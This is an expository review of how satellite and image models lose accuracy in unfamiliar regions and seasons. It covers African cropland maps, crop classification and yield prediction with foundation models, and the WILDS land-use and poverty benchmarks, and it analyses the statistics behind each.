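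WorldCereal's global precision of 0.71 is a poor guide to its precision in Mali. Its scores imply that about 29% of the samples were cropland and that the false-positive rate was 16%. With the same error rates, precision would be about 0.11 in a region where 2% of the land is cropped. The true figure is probably higher, because the sampling took account of where WorldCereal and WorldCover disagreed, and so may have included a high proportion of difficult places.

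Esri's map was the most accurate of the seven in Africa, at 83%, but that is only weak evidence that it finds most of the cropland. It also had the highest accuracy, or tied for it, in Kenya, Mali and Zambia in the earlier comparison, where it found only 38% of the cropland on average.

A newer map isn't necessarily a better one. Lou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *An annual cropland extent dataset for Africa at 30 m spatial resolution*, produced yearly maps from 2000 to 2022 and scored them on Kerner and colleagues' reference points. The mean F1 score was 0.54, against 0.65 for GLAD, which has the same pixel size. In Mali it was 0.23 and in Togo 0.45. (The text of the paper gives an F1 score of 0.92 for countries such as Kenya and Mali, but its own table has 0.66 and 0.23, which fit the precision and recall beside them.)

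The F1 score was 0.86 on the researchers' own validation samples. The way they collected training data may explain much of the gap. Without a new field survey, they took labels from places where existing maps agreed, and kept only points at the centre of a uniform square 150 metres across. Such a square covers 2.25 hectares, more than most smallholders farm in total. Small plots and fields with scattered trees would rarely qualify. The researchers held back 30% of these samples for validation, and if the 0.86 comes from those samples, it measures performance on the land that is easiest to classify.

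The clearest improvement was in Togo and used local labels. In *Cropland Mapping using Geospatial Embeddings*, Zvonkov, Tseng and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on labelled Togolese points, using embeddings from AlphaEarth and from Presto, a small foundation model for satellite time series. They scored the resulting maps alongside two existing ones.

| Map of Togo | Precision | Recall | F1 |
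|---|---|---|---|
| Presto embeddings, local labels | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| WorldCover | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| AlphaEarth embeddings, local labels | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| GLAD | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Both new maps found more of the cropland than the old ones did. At first the classifiers labelled far too much land as cropland, so the researchers counted a pixel as cropland only if its probability was at least 0.7. Raising the threshold is the natural adjustment where cropland is scarcer than in the training data, because it lowers the false-positive rate, though it also lowers recall somewhat. The AlphaEarth map still showed crops in some areas of shrubs and trees. Its embeddings were from 2021, later than the labels.

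The experiment doesn't separate the gain due to the embeddings from the gain due to training on Togolese points, because it included no classifier trained on those points without embeddings. It does show that a national map has become cheap to make. Computing the Presto embeddings for all of Togo took 16 hours and cost $313, and the classifier then produced the map in under five seconds.

### Detecting trees on Indian farms

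Unlike the African comparisons, a benchmark from the Indian state of Rajasthan separates how hard a region is in itself from how much worse a model does because it was never trained there. In *A Distribution Shift Benchmark for Smallholder Agroforestry*, Sachdeva, Lopez and colleagues (2024) had annotators mark individual trees on farmland in satellite images with 50-centimetre pixels. The researchers sorted the state's eight agro-climatic zones into four pairs by rainfall. They put one zone of each pair in the training group and held out the other, so both groups ranged from dry land to land with 600 to 900 millimetres of rain a year.

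The score is *average precision*, which averages a detector's precision over the levels of recall it reaches as its confidence threshold is lowered. A perfect detector scores 1. When the researchers compared two annotators' work on the same 400 images, the score was 0.86, a rough ceiling for any model.

| Model | Training zones | Score in the four training zones | Score in the other four zones |
|---|---|---|---|
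| Faster-RCNN | All eight | 0.778 | 0.631 |
| Faster-RCNN | Four | 0.778 | 0.441 |
| Grounding DINO | All eight | 0.821 | 0.667 |
| Grounding DINO | Four | 0.814 | 0.495 |

When Faster-RCNN, a standard object detector, was trained on four zones, it scored 0.34 lower in the other four. Even when trained on images from all eight, it scored 0.15 lower in those four, so a little under half of the drop occurs because those zones are harder. The remaining 0.19 comes from leaving them out of training. A reader who had only the second row of the table would attribute the whole drop to distribution shift.

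Grounding DINO, a foundation model pretrained on ordinary photographs and text, did better everywhere but lost nearly as much, 0.17, when the four zones were absent from training. Labels from those zones were more useful. With just ten labelled images from them, Faster-RCNN nearly matched Grounding DINO. Mammadov and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizability of Foundation Models*, found similar limits to pretraining on satellite data when mapping cocoa grown under trees in West Africa. Pretraining didn't improve results where labels were plentiful, and it gave only a limited advantage in a new country without labels.

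The Rajasthan researchers also checked an existing map of India's trees, made from 3-metre images, against their own tree counts. R² was 0.81 in the best zone and about 0.33 to 0.35 in the two worst, which were also the two wettest. Trees probably stand out less where the ground around them is also green.

The benchmark probably leaves out some of the farms that a crop mask is most likely to miss. Sachdeva and colleagues used only images in which Esri's land-cover map classified more than 60% of the land as cropland or pasture. This would have excluded farms with enough trees for the map to show them as forest.

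## Recognising crops and predicting yields in another country

Once a crop mask has located the cropland, agencies usually want to know which crops are growing there and how much they will yield. Both tasks depend on timing even more than finding cropland does. Wheat and maize are both green for part of the year, and they differ in satellite images mainly in when they green up, peak and dry out. A model trained on one farming calendar can therefore mislabel crops under another, even if the images are sharp and the fields are large.

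### Growth curves and farming calendars

Clouds leave gaps in a crop's growth curve, the record of its NDVI through the season, so researchers often fit a smooth curve to the clear images that remain. Ma, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting AlphaEarth*, used a sum of waves:

NDVI(t) = c + a₁ cos(2πt) + b₁ sin(2πt) + a₂ cos(4πt) + b₂ sin(4πt)

Here t is the date as a fraction of a year, and c is the average level. The terms with a₁ and b₁ rise and fall once a year, and the terms with a₂ and b₂ twice, so the curve can fit a sharper peak or a second crop. The five coefficients summarise a season, and a classifier can learn from them instead of from dozens of images.

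The size of the yearly wave, √(a₁² + b₁²), doesn't depend on when farmers sow, but a₁ and b₁ do. If the same crop grows six months later, as it might in the southern hemisphere, both change sign while the other three coefficients stay the same. A classifier that learned to recognise the crop from a₁ and b₁ in Iowa would misclassify it in Argentina, although the crop and the shape of its curve haven't changed.

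Other models take images from just a few dates. The NDVI values in this table are invented but realistic.

| Crop and place | Late March | Mid-July | Early October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter wheat, Illinois | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Maize, Illinois | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Late-sown maize, Argentina | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A model trained in Illinois would label the Argentine maize as winter wheat, because the three values are identical. This is concept shift if the model receives no other inputs. Images from January and May would separate the crops, so the choice of dates contributes to the problem as much as the fields do.

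### One released model at 37 sites

Kolluru and colleagues tested the version of Prithvi that its developers had adapted with American crop labels. The model takes three images, without dates or coordinates, and assigns each 30-metre pixel to one of 13 classes, such as maize, winter wheat, forest or open water. The researchers ran it unchanged at 37 sites in 12 countries, as a ministry might after downloading it, and scored it against existing regional crop maps.

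| Region | Sites | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Accuracy after merging three pairs of classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| South America | 7 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| Canada | 9 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| Europe | 9 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

Europe is wealthy and has excellent farm records, yet it had the lowest accuracy, ranging from 0.24 at Ravenna in Italy to 0.56 at Thizy-les-Bourgs in France. A wealthy region can still have these errors if the model's labels came from somewhere else. Canada had the lowest macro-F1 because a few land-cover classes fill most of its scenes and the model often missed the crops in the rest.

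For the last column, the researchers merged forest with wetlands, alfalfa with fallow land, and sorghum with "other", because the model often confused these pairs. Confusing two merged classes no longer counts as an error, so accuracy could only go up. South America and Canada drew nearly level with the United States, so most of their deficit came from these few distinctions, which may also be defined differently in regional legends. Europe gained four points and remained 22 behind. The researchers chose the pairs from the same results they then rescored, so the gains are somewhat larger than a new user should expect.

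None of the 37 sites is in Africa or Asia, because the method needs an existing crop map to score against and the four used cover only the Americas and Europe. Those maps also contain errors. The European one is reported to be about 80% accurate, so even a perfect prediction would disagree with it on roughly a fifth of the land.

### Moving only the observation window

At eight of the sites, Kolluru and colleagues ran the model twice on the same land in the same year, once with three images that followed the local growing season and once with three from outside it. The table also gives the model's mean confidence, the average probability it assigned to the class it predicted.

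| Site | Accuracy, in season | Accuracy, off season | Confidence, in season | Confidence, off season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearney, Nebraska | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Urbana, Illinois | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Santa Maria, Brazil | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Wichita Falls, Texas | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Rainy River, Canada | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Thizy-les-Bourgs, France | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
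| Dimmitt, Texas | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Giurgiu, Romania | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

On average, accuracy fell from 63% to 36%, while confidence fell only from 68% to 61%. In Romania, accuracy fell by more than half and confidence hardly changed. The model's confidence would have given someone without local labels little warning of the drop in accuracy, although a different measure of uncertainty rose at all eight sites.

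Most of the decline was in crop classes, whose F1 scores fell to between 12% and 19% of their in-season values. Land-cover classes such as open water and natural vegetation kept 66% to 93% of theirs. Water looks much the same all year, but maize stubble in January is hard to tell from other stubble. At Kearney, the share of the scene classified as "other" rose from under 1% to 39%, with a precision of zero and a mean confidence of 0.77.

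The spacing of the images also matters. At 20 sites, the researchers tried hundreds of combinations of dates within the growing season. Accuracy was highest with about 75 days between images and changed little from 45 to 90 days. With less than 30 days between images, it was about 11 points lower, because three images of nearly the same growth stage contain little more information than one. A ministry that wants a map early in the season has to accept some of that loss. The best spacing was 75 days for maize and soybeans and 90 for wheat and mixed farming, so no single spacing suits every region, even if the images are centred on the right date.

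Kolluru and colleagues conclude that much of the decline between continents comes from the timing of the images. Their experiment shows that mistimed images can cause a drop that large, since the average drop exceeds the 24-point gap between the United States and Europe, but not that they caused the European gap. In the main test, the dates were similar: the middle image was taken between 23 May and 9 August at the European sites and between 8 May and 6 August at the American ones. Similar dates don't guarantee similar growth stages, because wheat near Seville ripens weeks before wheat in northern France. Still, the two European sites in the table reached only 0.56 and 0.43 with in-season images, so a good part of Europe's deficit probably has other causes, such as different crops and different legends.

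The study covers one model, with one run per site. The model's encoder is designed to accept dates and coordinates, and supplying them might have helped.

### What global pretraining adds

Prithvi's encoder was pretrained on images from around the world, which may have narrowed the gap but didn't remove it. Kolluru and colleagues ran the same test on Prithvi's predecessor, a smaller model that NASA and IBM pretrained on American images. The newer model was 5.5 points more accurate at the American sites and 10.5 points more accurate at the European ones, but only 4.1 points more accurate in Canada. Because the models differ in both size and pretraining data, the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

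Goyal and colleagues ran two tests of the AlphaEarth embeddings, which differed in difficulty. In the first, they used five American counties, in California, Illinois, Kansas, Mississippi and Nebraska, training classifiers on four and testing them on the fifth, with each county held out in turn. Classifiers using the embeddings had a mean macro-F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.37 to 0.45 for those using three compact sets of conventional features, which summarised reflectance, NDVI and the fitted seasonal curve. With the seasonal curve alone, a classifier mistook 42% of maize for soybeans, against 3% with embeddings. The embeddings' advantage in unfamiliar counties was large, but AlphaEarth's own training data included land-cover records, and the researchers didn't check whether those overlapped with the American crop map that supplied the labels.

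The second test moved the classifiers between the United States and India, using maize, rice and wheat, the three crops in both datasets.

| Features and training data | Tested in India | Tested in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, same country | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Embeddings, other country | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| NDVI features, other country | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Seasonal-curve features, other country | 0.48 | 0.61 |
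| Embeddings, other country plus 50 local fields per crop | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Embeddings, only the 50 local fields per crop | 0.64 | 0.97 |

The embeddings kept 16% of their within-region score when the classifier was trained in the United States and tested in India, and 28% in the other direction. The NDVI and seasonal-curve features kept 60% to 93%, though of lower starting scores. In a typical run with embeddings, the American classifier labelled 96% of the Indian fields as maize, and the Indian classifier labelled every American field as wheat. About 83% of the Indian fields with these three crops grow wheat, so labelling every field as wheat would give a macro-F1 of 0.30, nearly twice the embeddings' score.

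Part of this failure again comes from a fixed window. The Indian crops belong to the rabi season, which runs from about November to April. AlphaEarth summarises calendar years, so the 2021 embedding misses the start of the season and includes whatever farmers grew after the harvest. The Indian NDVI features had an advantage because the researchers computed them over the actual season. The researchers also averaged the embeddings over a square of 2.56 hectares, about 17 times the median Indian field, while the NDVI features came from the field itself. These mismatches can't fully explain the failure, because the same embeddings scored 0.83 when the classifier trained on Indian labels. The embeddings therefore contained useful information about Indian crops that a classifier trained on American fields couldn't extract.

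Local labels restored most of the accuracy. Models trained on fifty local fields per crop did better without the foreign data than with it. Even with only five local fields per crop and no foreign data, they scored 0.50 in India. Across all feature sets, training on local fields alone was at least as good as adding the foreign data in 27 of 30 comparisons.

The American score of 0.97 is less impressive than it looks because 98% of the American rice fields are in one county and 96% of the wheat fields are in another. A classifier given only the county instead of images would have a macro-F1 of 0.71. The Indian figure is a better guide to what a few dozen labels achieve. The experiment also covered only three crops, one Indian season and 46 American rice fields, and its transfer score in India varied from 0.10 to 0.35 depending on the type of classifier.

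### Unseen islands and unseen counties

A newer benchmark keeps the quality of the labels the same while changing the place. Wolters, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *PLANTEUR*, assembled 2,750 image series from six French overseas territories in the Caribbean, South America and the Indian Ocean. The labels come from the same farm registry that covers mainland France, and there are seven crop classes, including sugarcane, banana and pineapple, plus a background class for everything else. The researchers then trained models on four territories and tested them on a fifth. (Saint-Martin, the sixth, was too small to test on.)

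The score is the mean IoU of the eight classes, out of 100.

| Model | Tested territories also in training | Tested territory absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| OlmoEarth v1.2, fine-tuned | 40.8 | 25.3 |
| OlmoEarth v1.3 embeddings, 128 numbers | 36.9 | 24.1 |
| U-TAE, a network without pretraining | 35.8 | 21.6 |
| AlphaEarth embeddings | 27.7 | 15.8 |
| A map with no crops at all | 10.1 | 10.5 |

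The models kept roughly 55% to 65% of their scores. Ai2's announcement of the benchmark, *A crop-mapping benchmark for the tropics*, puts the loss at "roughly half", which is more accurate if one first subtracts the score of the empty map. By that measure, the best model kept 48% of its skill and AlphaEarth kept 30%. U-TAE, which had no global pretraining, did better than the AlphaEarth embeddings in both columns, but it trained in full on the benchmark's labels, while the embeddings fed only a simple linear classifier.

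Some of the apparent loss comes from the scoring. Several islands lack some of the crops, and the researchers counted a missing class as zero. An island with four of the seven crops therefore couldn't score above 62.5, even with a perfect map. The first column isn't affected, because it pools all the territories, so every class is present.

Results varied widely between territories. The best model scored 36.5 on Martinique, 32.9 on Guadeloupe and 16.8 in Guyane. Martinique and Guadeloupe are near neighbours, so leaving out one kept a similar island in the training data. On Réunion, AlphaEarth scored 9.9, barely more than the empty map's 9.3. Réunion is in the southern hemisphere, and its growing season is out of step with the period the images cover. No model produced useful results on Mayotte, where 99% of the test pixels are background.

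PLANTEUR also shows that foreign labels, which were a hindrance in India, can help, depending on the model and the ratio of foreign to local labels. With 100 labelled tropical pixels per class, adding an equal number per class from mainland France raised the fine-tuned OlmoEarth model's score from 28.8 to 30.7. Adding all the mainland data instead lowered AlphaEarth's score from 21.9 to 13.8. The mainland has no sugarcane, bananas, pineapples or tropical tubers, and its millions of labelled pixels overwhelmed the few hundred tropical ones.

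Ai2, a research institute in Seattle, built both the benchmark and the OlmoEarth models that lead it. *OlmoEarth v1.3* (Tseng, Bastani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newest of these models learned to reconstruct several existing maps as well as satellite images during pretraining. One of those maps, the US Cropland Data Layer, has 133 classes and covers only the United States. Although the images may come from around the world, much of the detailed crop information therefore comes from one country.

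The benchmark probably understates how hard it is to recognise crops on tropical farms. Farmers in these territories only have to register their land if they take part in the European Union's farm subsidy scheme, and many of the smallest don't. Wolters and colleagues had to drop coffee, cocoa and vanilla because so few parcels growing them were on record.

A smaller American study offers weaker evidence. *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models for Agriculture Applications* (Shang, Das and Eldawy, 2026) tests three pretrained models in four states, using separate areas within each state for training and testing. SpectralGPT had a mean IoU for crops of 26 in North Carolina and 7 in California, and Prithvi scored close to zero in California. Neither model found any winter wheat in any state. But the researchers didn't report scores for the areas where they trained the models, so it's unclear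 how much accuracy fell in the new areas. Prithvi also failed to find open water in North Carolina, with an IoU of 0.1 against SpectralGPT's 90. Water looks similar across a state, so that failure more likely came from how the researchers adapted the model. They ran each model once and are still checking the results of the third, SatMAE, for an error.

### Yields and negative R²

Predicting a crop's yield is harder than recognising the crop, because two maize fields can look equally green and produce different harvests. Many things that affect the harvest, such as the crop variety or the amount of fertiliser, are only partly visible from above. Even within one rich country, the relationship between a field's appearance in an image and its yield changes from place to place.

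Ma and colleagues predicted county yields in the American Corn Belt from AlphaEarth embeddings and from conventional features, which combined satellite growth curves with temperature and rainfall. Models trained on counties from the whole region had an R² between 0.75 and 0.80 for maize and soybeans with either set of inputs. The researchers then trained models on the eastern states and tested them on the western ones, and vice versa.

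| Crop and direction | R², embeddings | R², conventional features |
|---|---|---|
| Maize, east to west | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| Maize, west to east | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Soybeans, east to west | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Soybeans, west to east | 0.39 | 0.59 |

The conventional features kept most of their accuracy, while the embeddings lost nearly all of it in one direction. Judging from the reported errors, maize yields vary about one and a half times as much in the west as in the east, so training data from the east don't cover the full range. According to Kolluru and colleagues, this work also found that accuracy collapsed when the models were applied to Argentina.

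An R² of −0.28 means that the squared errors were 28% larger than they would have been if someone had given every western county the western average. That doesn't necessarily make the predictions worthless. The squared error has two parts, the model's average error (its bias) and the scatter around it:

R² = 1 − (bias² + variance of the remaining errors) / variance of the true yields

Suppose yields in a region have a standard deviation of 1 tonne per hectare, and a model overestimates every field's yield by exactly 1.2 tonnes per hectare. Its R² is 1 − 1.2²/1², or −0.44, but knowing the region's true average yield would be enough to correct every prediction. The same information wouldn't improve a model that had the same R² but no average bias, so you can't tell from a negative R² alone how hard a model's errors are to fix.

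As with the trees in Rajasthan, a large error in a new region isn't always caused by moving the model there. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Climate-Aware Crop Yield Prediction with Earth Observation Data* (Chakravarty, 2025) tested models on whole American farm regions left out of training and often found negative R² values. One model that used weather records had a typical soybean error of 6.2 bushels per acre in the Heartland, where it was trained, and 19.3 in the semi-arid Prairie Gateway. But the same kind of model trained in the Prairie Gateway still had an error of 11.7 there. So a little less than half of the increase came from the Prairie Gateway being harder to predict, perhaps because the model had no data on irrigation.

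### How much a country's average explains

*Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?* (Adjei, 2026) tests whether pretrained models can help predict smallholder maize yields in an African country with no training data. The dataset has 6,404 observations from Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, Rwanda and Tanzania. Adjei compared embeddings from the older Prithvi model, embeddings from a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, and conventional satellite and rainfall features, each with three types of regression.

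In one test, Adjei split the observations randomly into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth. R² was between 0.17 and 0.30. In the other, Adjei trained on four countries and tested on the fifth, and R² was negative for all nine combinations, between −0.03 and −0.09. The best Prithvi result in the random test was hardly better than the best from conventional features (0.30 against 0.29), and the differences in the country test were far smaller than the variation between countries.

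Every fold of the random test mixes all five countries, although Adjei describes the test as measuring within-country performance. A model can therefore do well by identifying a field's country and predicting that country's average yield. Adjei's summary statistics are enough to calculate how well this alone would do. The overall mean yield is 2,769 kilograms per hectare, with a standard deviation of 1,825.

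| Country | Observations (n) | Mean yield, kg/ha | Standard deviation | n × (mean − 2,769)², millions | R² from guessing the mean of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 1,396 | 3,278 | 1,592 | 362 | −0.17 |
| Malawi | 1,552 | 1,918 | 1,366 | 1,124 | −0.68 |
| Nigeria | 955 | 1,256 | 1,222 | 2,186 | −2.12 |
| Rwanda | 1,138 | 3,993 | 1,874 | 1,705 | −0.63 |
| Tanzania | 1,363 | 3,255 | 1,669 | 322 | −0.14 |

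The fifth column adds up to about 5,700 million, which is the variation between countries. The total variation is 6,403 × 1,825², or about 21,330 million. Giving every field its country's average would therefore produce an R² of 0.27, the ratio of the two, without using any images. Five of the nine models in the random test did worse. The best of the nine reached 0.30. If it had learned the five country averages perfectly, it would have explained only about 4% or 5% of the variation among fields within countries.

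The models may have captured some of the differences between neighbouring fields and only some of the differences between countries, so this doesn't prove that they merely recognised countries. Adjei also trained them on the logarithm of yield, which tends to pull predictions below the average and lowers R² slightly. Separate scores for each country within the random test would show whether the models can tell fields apart within a country. Until someone reports them, the random-fold result is poor evidence that these models can distinguish a good field from a bad one, which is one reason to distrust random folds for this purpose.

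For the country test, Adjei calculated R² by pooling the predictions for all five countries and comparing them with the overall mean. When each country is compared with its own mean, the average R² is much lower, between −0.47 and −0.63. The table's last column shows why the task is so hard. The other four countries average about 2,500 kilograms per hectare, while Rwanda averages 3,993, so using their average as the guess for Rwanda gives an error of about 1,490. Dividing that error by Rwanda's standard deviation and squaring gives 0.63, so the guess has an R² of −0.63. Guessing this way for every country gives a pooled R² of about −0.14. The trained models did better, so the images contributed some information.

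Adjei attributes the failure mainly to label shift, the difference in yield levels between countries. Label shift alone can't explain it, because a model that could determine yields from images would predict high yields in Rwanda without having trained there. The images evidently didn't show what makes Rwandan yields higher. Some of the difference may come from how the data were collected, since the observations mix household surveys with agronomic trials, and trial plots often yield more than ordinary farms.

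The study is a narrow test of foundation models. The older Prithvi was pretrained on American images, so the result is weak evidence about global pretraining. Its developers designed it for a series of images, but Adjei gave it a single composite per season, which removed the growth curve. The images extended 500 metres around each field, much farther than a typical smallholder's plot. The Nigerian figures are district statistics assigned to the centre of each district. But leaving Nigeria out didn't help, and R² with the conventional features fell to between −0.14 and −0.28.

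Official statistics might improve predictions without a new model. If they matched the averages in the table, guessing each country's own average instead of the other countries' mean would raise the pooled R² from −0.14 to 0.27. But a national average is the same for every farmer, so it can't identify the ones whose harvest failed.

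## Land-use, household-object and medical images

Models that identify schools, stoves or tumours also lose accuracy in new places. Their errors have causes unrelated to farming calendars, such as recent construction and the way a hospital prepares its tissue samples.

### Buildings and land use

The WILDS collection of tests, by Koh and colleagues, includes FMoW (Functional Map of the World). In this test, a model must classify a colour satellite image as one of 62 types of building or land use, such as a school, a shopping mall or a road bridge. In the original 2021 experiment, the researchers trained a network on 76,863 images from before 2013 and tested it on images of other locations. The training images came from every region, but Africa and Oceania had the fewest.

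| Region | Accuracy on images from before 2013 | Accuracy on images from 2016 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% |
| All images | 59.7% | 53.0% |

Africa went from the second-highest accuracy to by far the lowest. A shortage of African training images can't fully explain the drop, because the model reached 69% accuracy on older images from Africa with the same training set. A developer who tested the model only on images from the same period as its training data would have found no problem in Africa.

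The researchers then replaced half of the training images with newer ones, keeping the total the same. Accuracy rose from 32.3% to 48.6% in the worst region and from 53.0% to 57.4% on average, narrowing the gap from 21 points to 9. Outdated training data therefore caused much of the gap, but not all of it.

Koh and colleagues suggest that Africa may have changed more than other regions over the period. They also point to label shift, since the African images contain many more single homes and far fewer recreational facilities. This regional difference probably isn't the main cause, though. The researchers found no comparably large change in the mix of categories between the two periods, so the African mix was probably already unusual when accuracy there was high. New equipment doesn't seem to be the cause either, since accuracy declined gradually, with no sharp drop when a new satellite,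 WorldView-3, began supplying images in 2014.

The model had little training data from Oceania, as from Africa, but its accuracy on recent images was highest in Oceania. Koh and colleagues think this is because Oceania's buildings and roads resemble those of regions with plenty of data. The number of training images from a region is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model will do there. Koh and colleagues also considered including a test of object recognition for self-driving cars in WILDS, but left it out because moving between locations caused no appreciable loss in performance. They chose the ten datasets in WILDS for their large performance drops, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often a change of location causes a large drop.

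### Wealth in unfamiliar countries

PovertyMap, another WILDS test, measures how well a model estimates household wealth. Aid programmes can use such estimates to choose recipients. The test covers 19,669 survey locations in 23 African countries. Each location has a satellite image with 30-metre pixels, a measure of light at night and a wealth index based on what households own.

The score is the Pearson correlation, r, between predicted and actual wealth. It is 1 if the predictions, plotted against the true values, fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Unlike R², r doesn't fall if a model overestimates every location in a country by the same amount. A model with a good r within a country therefore ranks places there well, but its wealth estimates may still be wrong.

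In the original experiment, r was 0.82 for countries in the training data and 0.78 for other countries. The drop was larger, from 0.57 to 0.45, when Koh and colleagues scored urban and rural locations separately and took the lower result.

Much of the overall score comes from telling towns apart from villages. Suppose half of the locations are urban, and the urban average is two standard deviations above the rural one, measured by the spread within each group. A model that knows only which locations are urban would have an overall r of 0.71. If it also has a correlation of ρ within each group, and its predictions are scaled to minimise squared error, then

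r = √((1 + ρ²) / 2)

With ρ = 0.5, r is 0.79, close to the real result for new countries. A model can therefore reach an r near 0.8 with only a moderate ability to tell a poor village from a less poor one.

Most of the loss comes from the change of country. When the researchers kept the number of training images the same but drew them from all the countries, the correlation (r) for rural locations in the test countries rose from 0.46 to 0.60. Some of the loss may be due to concept shift. Metal roofs have been a sign of wealthier households in Kenya and Uganda, where poorer homes are thatched, but Koh and colleagues note that they may be a sign of poverty in other countries.

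The survey data also limit the rural scores. To protect privacy, the survey organisers move the recorded coordinates by up to 2 kilometres for urban locations and up to 10 kilometres for rural ones. The images extend only about 3.4 kilometres from their centre, so some rural images may not contain the surveyed village. These mismatches lower accuracy both in countries the model was trained on and in new ones, and a better training method can't recover information missing from the image.

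### Training for the worst region

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which gives regions with many examples the most influence. *Group-robust training* instead minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. If L₁ to L_R are the average losses in R regions and q₁ to q_R are their shares of the training data, the two objectives are

ordinary: q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + … + q_R L_R

group-robust: the largest of L₁, L₂, …, L_R

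Suppose region A supplies 95% of the examples and region B 5%. One model has a loss of 0.20 in A and 0.60 in B, and another has 0.26 in A and 0.40 in B. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so it selects the first model (0.22 against 0.27), while group-robust training selects the second because its worst regional loss is lower (0.40 against 0.60). Group-robust training does this by repeatedly raising the weight of groups with high losses and lowering the weight of the others.

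Koh and colleagues tried the best-known version, Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), and it didn't help. Worst-region accuracy on FMoW was 30.8%, against 32.3% with ordinary training, and the lower of the urban and rural correlations on PovertyMap was 0.39, against 0.45. This was not a very fair test of whether Group DRO can help weak regions, because the training groups were years in FMoW, not regions, and countries in PovertyMap, not urban and rural areas.

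Grouping by region might not have improved accuracy on later African images either. The procedure gives extra weight to groups with high losses on the training images, and the model did well on African images from that period. It can't adjust for a weakness that appears only in later images.

### Adding the location to the image

A *location encoder* turns coordinates into an embedding that the model uses alongside the image. This is a natural response to concept shift. If a metal roof means different things in two countries, no model can interpret it correctly in both from the roof alone. A model that also receives the location can learn what the roof means in each country, if labels from both are available.

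Raw coordinates make poor inputs. Longitudes of 179° east and 179° west are only two degrees apart on the globe, but as numbers (179 and −179) they differ by 358. One simple encoder replaces latitude φ and longitude λ with four numbers,

sin φ, cos φ, sin λ, cos λ

and a small network turns these into an embedding. Nearby places now have similar inputs, even on either side of that line. A more elaborate encoder, GeoCLIP, learned beforehand to match photographs from the website Flickr with the places where people took them.

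Crasto and Rolf (2025), in *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts*, tested both encoders with several ways of combining location and image. To give the embedding a useful structure, they also trained it to predict which group a location belongs to (its continent for FMoW, and urban or rural for PovertyMap):

total loss = loss on the main task + 0.2 × loss on predicting the group

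Developers need the part that predicts the group only during training and can then discard it. The table compares ordinary and group-robust training with three methods that use GeoCLIP. "Joined" means appending the location embedding to the image features, here without the group-prediction loss. "Rescaled" means using the location to scale and shift each image feature. "Blended" means training a separate final layer for each group and mixing the layers' outputs according to the location.

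| Method | FMoW, average accuracy | FMoW, worst region | PovertyMap, overall r | PovertyMap, worse of urban and rural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.1% | 47.6% | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| Group-robust training | 65.0% | 50.0% | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Location, joined | 66.0% | 52.8% | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Location, rescaled | 66.9% | 51.7% | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Location, blended | 66.6% | 55.8% | 0.79 | 0.46 |

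Group-robust training with continents as the groups gained 2.4 points in the worst region but lost 2.1 points on average. On PovertyMap, it did worse than ordinary training on both measures. The best location method gained 8.2 points in the worst region of FMoW and lost only half a point on average. On PovertyMap, the gain came in countries with no training data, which is encouraging for agencies that want to map countries that lack surveys.

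Part of these gains comes from the coordinates. When Crasto and Rolf kept the same methods but replaced the coordinates with a group label, the worst-region score on FMoW fell from 55.8% to 51.7%, and the PovertyMap score from 0.57 to 0.43.

No method was best on both datasets. Blending was the best choice for FMoW but hardly better than ordinary training on PovertyMap, and Crasto and Rolf leave the reason for future work. A developer would need labels from the regions where the model performs poorly to find out which method to use, and in many countries those labels are missing.

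The choice of starting model mattered more than any of these methods on FMoW. With ordinary training, worst-region accuracy rose 15 points, from 32.3% in Koh and colleagues' 2021 study to 47.6% in Crasto and Rolf's. Crasto and Rolf started from CLIP, a large model pretrained to match web images with their captions, while Koh and colleagues used a smaller network pretrained on labelled photographs. In *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification under Spatial Domain Shift across Geographic Regions*, Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2025) came to a similar conclusion with DSGR, a new dataset they built because satellite data from regions such as Africa and Oceania are scarce. Recent methods designed for unfamiliar regions all had similarly weak results on DSGR, while ordinary training that started from CLIP was competitive with or better than the best of them.

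Changing only the network design seems to help less. *BELDE* (2026) tested several networks trained to map land cover from European colour images. All of them lost accuracy in two other regions, and in the harder one every network had an F1 score between 52% and 58%. Trees cover 59% of that region, compared with 35% of the European data, and built-up land covers 8% instead of 2%. Label shift may explain some of the loss, but the researchers didn't separate it from differences in how the land looks.

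### Household objects

Networks trained on ordinary photographs also lose accuracy in new regions. In *GeoNet* (2023), a network trained on American photographs to recognise 205 kinds of place classified 32% of African photographs correctly, 24 points below its accuracy on American ones. A network trained on Asian photographs was 23 points less accurate on African photographs than on Asian ones. The study found that both the design of objects and their surroundings differ between regions. Without a network trained on African photographs, it's unclear how much of the drop occurs because those photographs are harder to classify.

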